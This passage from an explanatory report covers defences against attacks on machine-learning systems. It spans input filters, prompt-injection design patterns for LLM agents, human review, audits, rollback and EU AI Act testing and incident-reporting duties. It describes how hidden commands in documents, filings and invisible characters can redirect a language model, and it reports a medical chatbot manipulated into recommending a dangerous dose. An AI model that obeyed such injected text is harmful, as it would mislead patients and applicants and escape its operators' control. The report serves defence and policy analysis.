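| Leak of a face recognition service's code and training data | offline storage, marked working data, answers limited to match or no match, and a robust model |
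| Copying a translation service through queries | nothing, because copying every language pair would take too much effort |
| A patterned hat that defeats face recognition | a varying threshold, cropping, or a person who would notice the pattern |
| Sound that defeats a speaker check | accepting only registered devices |
| Alleged copying of Google's search results by Bing | nothing |

They conclude that robust models help most when an attacker has stolen the model's data or when customers receive a copy of the model that they can take apart. The recommendations are plausible, but they are judgements made after the event rather than measured effects.

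The tax platform case is the only one of the eight that involved a confirmed crime against a bank, health service or public body. A robust model would not have helped there, because the face recognition correctly matched a false video to the victim's photograph. Many attacks that people carried out without machine learning don't use small calculated changes either, so including them would probably have strengthened the argument against robust models.

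### Checks on the input

An input check is meant to catch or clean a manipulated input before it reaches the model. For medical images, a detector can flag unusual patterns, or a denoiser can smooth them away. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that such methods give no guarantee when they fail to detect or remove the change. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for noise that fools both the detector and the model.

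Text filters have a similar weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider a booking assistant that rejects messages on other topics. They expect it to refuse some legitimate requests, while an attacker could still get through by adding a command to a booking request.

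Even a good filter creates work. Suppose a public body receives 100,000 documents a day, ten of which contain hidden commands. A filter that catches 90% of the commands and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents would find nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of staff time a day and delay about 1,000 people's applications.

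An operator can also restrict who may submit inputs. Raff and colleagues suggest asking users to sign up with a credit card or obtain an access key, so that gaining access takes more effort than fooling the model. A company selling predictions online can reasonably do this, but a benefits office that required a credit card would exclude some of the people it exists to serve.

### A second source of evidence

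A second check helps most if the attacker needs something different to pass it. If the two checks miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of attacks and their errors are independent, then

*share of attacks that pass both = m₁ · m₂*

Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but they would still miss 10% if every attack that fools the first also fools the second. Two liveness detectors trained on similar videos may be close to this worst case. Similarly, calling a customer back adds no protection if the thief has the customer's phone.

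Requiring two checks also rejects more genuine users. If one check rejects 2% of them and the other 3%, requiring both would reject about 5% when the errors are independent. In a service with a million users, the second check would add more than 29,000 rejections. The operator then needs another way to let those people in, which attackers may also try to use.

The value of the defences recommended for the Chinese tax platform depends on how they are implemented. The photographs and personal data that the fraudsters bought would not include fingerprints. But a phone's fingerprint reader normally checks only that the finger matches one registered on that phone, so the authority would have to enrol people's prints itself. Registering people in person and issuing a cryptographic key on the spot would be more secure, but it would require offices, staff and travel. Criminals could also still pay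 people to register, much as the Hong Kong launderers used willing account holders.

### Limits on what a language model may do

David C argues in the NCSC's post that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, because a language model doesn't separate commands from data as a database can. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with special privileges that an outsider can trick into misusing them. He recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and he doubts that language models suit systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

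One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading an applicant's letter could then do only what the applicant could do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on a related principle, that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | Restriction | What inserted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
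| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the user's message |
| Plan first | the model fixes its steps before reading outside data | change the content, such as the wording of an email |
| One document at a time | a separate model call reads each document and returns a value in a fixed format | falsify the value for its own document |
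| Two models | the model that can act never reads untrusted text; the model that reads it can't act | falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Program first | the model writes a program, which then processes the data | change the data the program handles |
| Shorter context | software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | influence the earlier search |

Their example of a diagnosis chatbot shows how such restrictions can make a system less useful. The chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, gets an answer from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. If software deletes the patient's message before the explanation, a command in the message can survive in the summary. Deleting the summary too prevents this, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. A third version records the symptoms in a form with no free text. The form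 can't carry a command, and the chatbot stays mostly as useful if the symptoms fit the form. It doesn't stop a patient, or malicious code on the patient's device, from entering false symptoms.

A chatbot that only highlights passages from a drug's leaflet can't invent advice, but a manipulated search could make it leave out a warning. A system that ranks CVs or tenders could score each document in a separate model call, so that hidden text in one couldn't lower a rival's score. Courts would find these designs harder to use for draft rulings, because legal arguments don't fit into a few fixed fields.

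CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, writes a program first, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks its rules before every action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, with comparable task performance. Defences that rely on prompts or extra training remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

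In CaMeL, the model writes its program before seeing any tool output, so developers must describe the format of every output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds this necessary for reasonable performance and describes it as a modest, one-time task. That may be optimistic for a hospital with many old systems and incomplete documentation.

*APPA* (2026) describes another system that tracks where data came from. The system allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs, and its utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%. Even if the runs were independent, the true attack success rate could still be about 0.2%, and an attacker who studied the system might do better. How much utility the protection removes depends on how well the same agent works without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that cautious restrictions can block legitimate tasks, such as following instructions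 in an outside document.

### Human review

Organisations that limit what a model can do often require a person to approve its risky actions. The chance of catching an attack this way is the share of decisions reviewed multiplied by the share of attacks that reviewers recognise. If a service reviews 10% of its decisions and reviewers recognise half of the attacks they see, it catches 5% of attacks.

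People are poor at recognising some manipulated inputs. The radiologists in Mirsky's study misread most of the altered scans even after being warned, and those in Wang and colleagues' study missed about two thirds of the fake X-rays based on real ones. Court staff in Bahia and Connecticut found hidden commands, but court records don't provide a detection rate.

In these examples, people look at the manipulated file itself. Someone who reviews an AI summary may have fewer clues, because a false summary can look normal. In the diagnosis example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a doctor to notice an openly malicious message in the summary but not one hidden in invisible characters.

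Frequent approval requests can also make reviewers careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and *APPA* makes a similar point about "approval fatigue". Neither paper measures the effect in a bank, hospital or public body, but it could plausibly arise where attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and a reviewer handles 200 requests a day, they would see an attack once every 50 working days on average.

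The operator could instead ask for approval only when untrusted data would influence a consequential action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work that reduces approval requests in roughly this way while still completing tasks. The system would need to reliably track where its data came from, or it would fail to request approval when it is needed.

### Monitoring and rollback

Attackers often need several attempts, so operators can detect an attack in a system's logs before it succeeds. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and responding to failed attempts to use its tools. In a hospital or benefits office, full logs would also contain much sensitive information, which the operator would have to protect. Raff and colleagues suggest comparing each customer's behaviour with what the operator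 knows about them. For example, a translation customer in France who queries many language pairs, but none that include French, deserves a closer look but may be honest.

They also recommend checking a random sample of decisions thoroughly, whether or not anything looks wrong. If auditors examine *n* decisions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below the value of *p* that satisfies

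*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

An audit of 3,000 decisions that found no attacks would put the attack rate below about 0.1%. At 20 minutes per decision, it would take 1,000 hours. Even at a rate of 0.1%, if an attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary error, defending a 95% accurate model would be worthwhile only if the defence lowered accuracy by less than about 0.94 percentage points. The audit can therefore help an operator decide whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every attack, which would be unsafe for attacks that erase tumours from scans unless the auditors had later scans or biopsy results to compare.

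Regular retraining can make an attack stop working before the attacker has used it much. Raff and colleagues mention quarterly retraining as a slow version of this defence. But in fraud detection, retraining can teach the model that missed frauds are legitimate, so the bank needs a way to check new labels before using them.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the data or model. Raff and colleagues propose adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to each training example and its label. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and the operator can go back to the last good version. The operator then loses whatever the model learned from honest data since that version, which may include how to recognise the newest fraud methods. Signatures also don't reveal a label that was wrong when it was signed, such as a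 fraud the bank itself recorded as a legitimate payment.

Restoring an earlier version of the model corrects only future decisions. To repair past ones, the operator has to work out from its logs which decisions the faulty model influenced, then contact the people affected. Some of these decisions can't be reversed. A hospital can't undo a biopsy, and a bank may not recover a transfer that has already left the country, though it may be able to reopen a rejected loan application.

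## Legal duties to test, report and repair

The law may require operators to maintain a certain level of security and to report when it fails, so they can't decide questions of cost entirely for themselves. The courts in Brazil and Connecticut punished the people who hid commands in filings. The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties on those who build and use AI systems, and it names several of the attacks they must resist. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties until at least December 2027.

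### Which systems are high-risk

Article 55 of the Act sets cybersecurity rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. Article 15 sets security requirements for AI systems, but only "high-risk" ones. These are AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include credit assessment, employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

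A lender's model for predicting default is therefore high-risk, and software that sorts CVs for a public employer is, in principle, high-risk too. A model that scores payments for fraud doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness, so the credit assessment entry doesn't by itself make it high-risk.

Annex III also has an entry for biometric systems, but it may not cover every face or voice check. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows separate definitions for verification and identification. Verification compares a person's data with data they provided earlier, as a bank does when it checks a selfie against an identity card. Identification compares a person's data with the data of people in a database. Searching all earlier selfies for the man in the wig would be closer to identification. The European Commission's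 guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft in August, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. A bank is a deployer if it buys a face check and a provider if it builds its own credit model. Public authorities can be either. The duties to make a system secure and to report serious incidents fall mainly on the provider.

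### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers usually call both "robustness", so a developer who reads only the robustness paragraph would miss the rules on attacks.

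Those rules require measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks. The Act lists data poisoning, tampering with a trained model, adversarial examples, model evasion and attacks on confidentiality, which include model extraction. The list is not exhaustive, so the rules may also cover prompt injection and false faces, which are not on it.

Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear when fixed rules written by people replaced the model. Prompt injection meets this test, because software that follows fixed rules has no language model to mislead. Video injection probably doesn't, since a false video could also defeat a comparison based on fixed rules. The provider would still have to deal with video injection, because Article 15 also covers attacks on weaknesses in the rest of the system.

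The article is less clear about ordinary users who cheat. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", which describes an intruder in a hospital network better than a loan applicant whom the bank has invited to apply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave some risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, and suggest that the standard for attacks is slightly lower because providers have less control over attackers. A hospital supplier could therefore argue that adversarial training would reduce accuracy too much, but would need to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

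Providers also choose how to measure accuracy, and their choice can make a weak model look robust. When Fok and colleagues attacked their fraud model, it caught far fewer frauds but its accuracy barely changed. A lender whose borrowers rarely default could get the same misleading result by reporting accuracy alone.

The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 mention only technical measures. Another article can require procedures such as calling a customer back or having a radiologist check a scan, because it obliges deployers to take technical and organisational steps to follow the provider's instructions. That article doesn't require a hospital to have a radiologist check scans if the instructions don't call for it.

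Providers will be able to show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical rules that the Commission has approved. The Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but they were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

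### The new dates

| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III use, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Either kind, supplied before its date | only after a significant change in design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |

The exemption for older systems covers a type of product, not just the copies already sold. If a company first sells a scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to private hospitals in 2031 without meeting Article 15. It would still have to follow medical device law.

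A significant redesign brings an older system under the full requirements, which may discourage some repairs. A provider that finds a weakness has a reason to prefer a small patch. It isn't clear whether retraining a credit model on altered applications would count as a significant redesign. Public bodies have more protection because their suppliers must meet the requirements by 2030, even if they leave a system unchanged.

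### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
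- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The latest deadline is normally 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. Because the deadline may run from when the deployer becomes aware, a bank that notices an incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March could leave the provider only six days to report it.

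The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that wants to patch a face check quickly should therefore notify them first and keep a copy of the old version. The authority has seven days to act on a report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the authority can order a recall and that failure to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

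The Commission's draft guidance interprets the reporting duty broadly. Latham & Watkins give the example of an AI system that misreads a medical test and causes harm only when a doctor acts on the result. That harm would still be reportable, and so would the refusal of a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. The Act required this guidance by August 2025, but the Commission published the draft almost two months late.

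The EU did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the parts of the Act that weren't postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, although the full regime for high-risk systems did not. But the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act, not only Article 15, and every system in use in December 2026 predates the new deadlines. On a plain reading, providers of these systems therefore don't have to report under Article 73 yet. A regulator might disagree, since the EU left the article's starting date unchanged.

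### Banks and medical devices

Article 73 also narrows the reporting duty for providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent duties under another EU law. They report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under the other law. For banks, the other law is most likely the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT risk in finance. The Commission's draft guidance addresses the overlap, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*.

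A similar limit applies to AI in medical devices. If an altered scan led an AI system to miss a tumour and the patient died, the death itself would fall under medical device law, not the reporting duty in Article 73. A count of attacks based only on AI Act reports would therefore omit the most serious hospital cases.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers risks, data and user interfaces throughout a product's life. The FDA has since put it on the B-list of its guidance agenda, among the topics it plans to finalise. It isn't established that the agency has done so, so manufacturers should not treat the draft as settled policy.

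The FDA has finished a narrower document that bears on repairs, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It covers a manufacturer's plan for future changes, submitted with its application to sell an AI device. Retraining a scan reader to resist an attack would be such a change, so a manufacturer has reason to think about repairs before an attack.

### Would a face-check fraud have to be reported?

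Suppose an impostor injects a false video into a face check that an EU bank bought from a supplier, opens an account in another person's name and borrows €8,000. If this happened in December 2026, the supplier would probably not have to report it under Article 73, because the system predates the new deadlines. The bank might still have duties under DORA or data protection law, depending on the conditions in each.

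If the fraud happened in 2028, with a system first sold that year, Article 73 would apply only if the face check counted as high-risk, however large the loss. In that case, accepting the video would probably count as an incident, since Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft guidance includes misclassifications among incidents.

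The harm is harder to classify because the Act doesn't say how much money amounts to serious harm to property. €8,000 may be too little to count as serious harm to a bank, but it may ruin a customer who has to repay it. If the impostor could also read the victim's financial records, a breach of data protection obligations might be a clearer ground for reporting.

If the incident qualifies, the supplier must report it to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the bank takes over this duty if it can't reach the supplier or gets no answer within 24 hours. If the bank had built the face check itself, it would be the provider and might have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the Act limits reporting for providers with equivalent duties. An outside supplier might not benefit from that limit.

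### Would a manipulated chatbot have to be reported?

Suppose researchers get a European medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, as Mindgard did with Doctronic's public chatbot in the United States. They tell the company, and no patient receives the advice. Article 73 doesn't require a report, whether or not the chatbot is high-risk, because the manipulation hasn't led to any of the listed harms. The researchers don't have to report it either, since the article applies only to providers and, in some cases, deployers.

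The company may still have to repair the flaw. If the chatbot is high-risk and the new requirements apply to it, Article 15 requires it to remain resilient, and the provider must regularly reassess the risks and monitor how the product performs after sale. This monitoring should pick up credible reports from researchers. However, the company could fix the flaw without telling the regulator, and a competitor whose product has the same flaw might never hear of it.

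If a patient took the dangerous dose and became seriously ill, the company would normally have 15 days to report. If the chatbot were a medical device, the illness would again fall under device law. According to Latham & Watkins, the Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, so the company that made the underlying language model might have a separate duty.

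### What Article 73 leaves out

Many of the cases described so far would not meet the conditions of Article 73 even if they had happened in the EU after the new deadlines. The journalists who passed voice checks reached only their own accounts, and the court in Bahia found the hidden command before it changed a ruling. Copying a bank's credit model might not be reportable either, although Article 15 requires resistance to such copying. The copy harms nobody's health, and it is uncertain whether the lost value would count as serious harm to property. Membership inference that revealed a patient's diagnosis would more likely be reportable, because it could breach data protection obligations.

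Attacks that nobody recognises also go unreported. A provider that records a poisoned fraud label as an ordinary missed fraud doesn't know there is an attack to report. The reporting deadline starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so a company that investigates its errors carefully may file more reports than a careless competitor.

### Arguments over mandatory disclosure

The European Commission says Article 73 is meant to detect risks early, hold providers accountable, allow quick action and build public trust. In the Hong Kong loan fraud of 2022 and 2023, the group applied to 20 banks and lenders, so an early report from the first one to notice the fraud could have helped the others look for the same identity cards. Voluntary databases are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting, because the organisation that knows most about an attack can choose not to report it.

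The strongest practical objection to these duties is the work they require. Latham & Watkins call the Commission's draft template extensive, and the EU cited a heavier compliance burden than expected when it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Hospitals and banks often can't tell an attack from an ordinary error within days. If they had to report every suspicious result, regulators might receive thousands of reports of errors caused by poor photographs or noisy telephone lines.

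A detailed account of an attack could reveal secrets or help the next attacker. This is a good reason not to publish the method, but a much weaker reason not to report it confidentially. Under Article 73, companies report to a regulator and don't have to publish their reports. Regulators would need to protect these files well, since a collection of working attacks on banks would be a target for theft.

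A short confidential report to the regulator of any confirmed bypass, including one by researchers, would fill the largest gap with only a modest burden. It could name the type of check, how it was bypassed and how it was repaired, and leave out customers' details. The regulator could then warn other operators that use the same product. Customers also need some information, though in less detail. A bank that tells customers nobody can copy their voiceprint should have to correct that statement once someone has got in with a cloned voice, and it can do so without explaining how.
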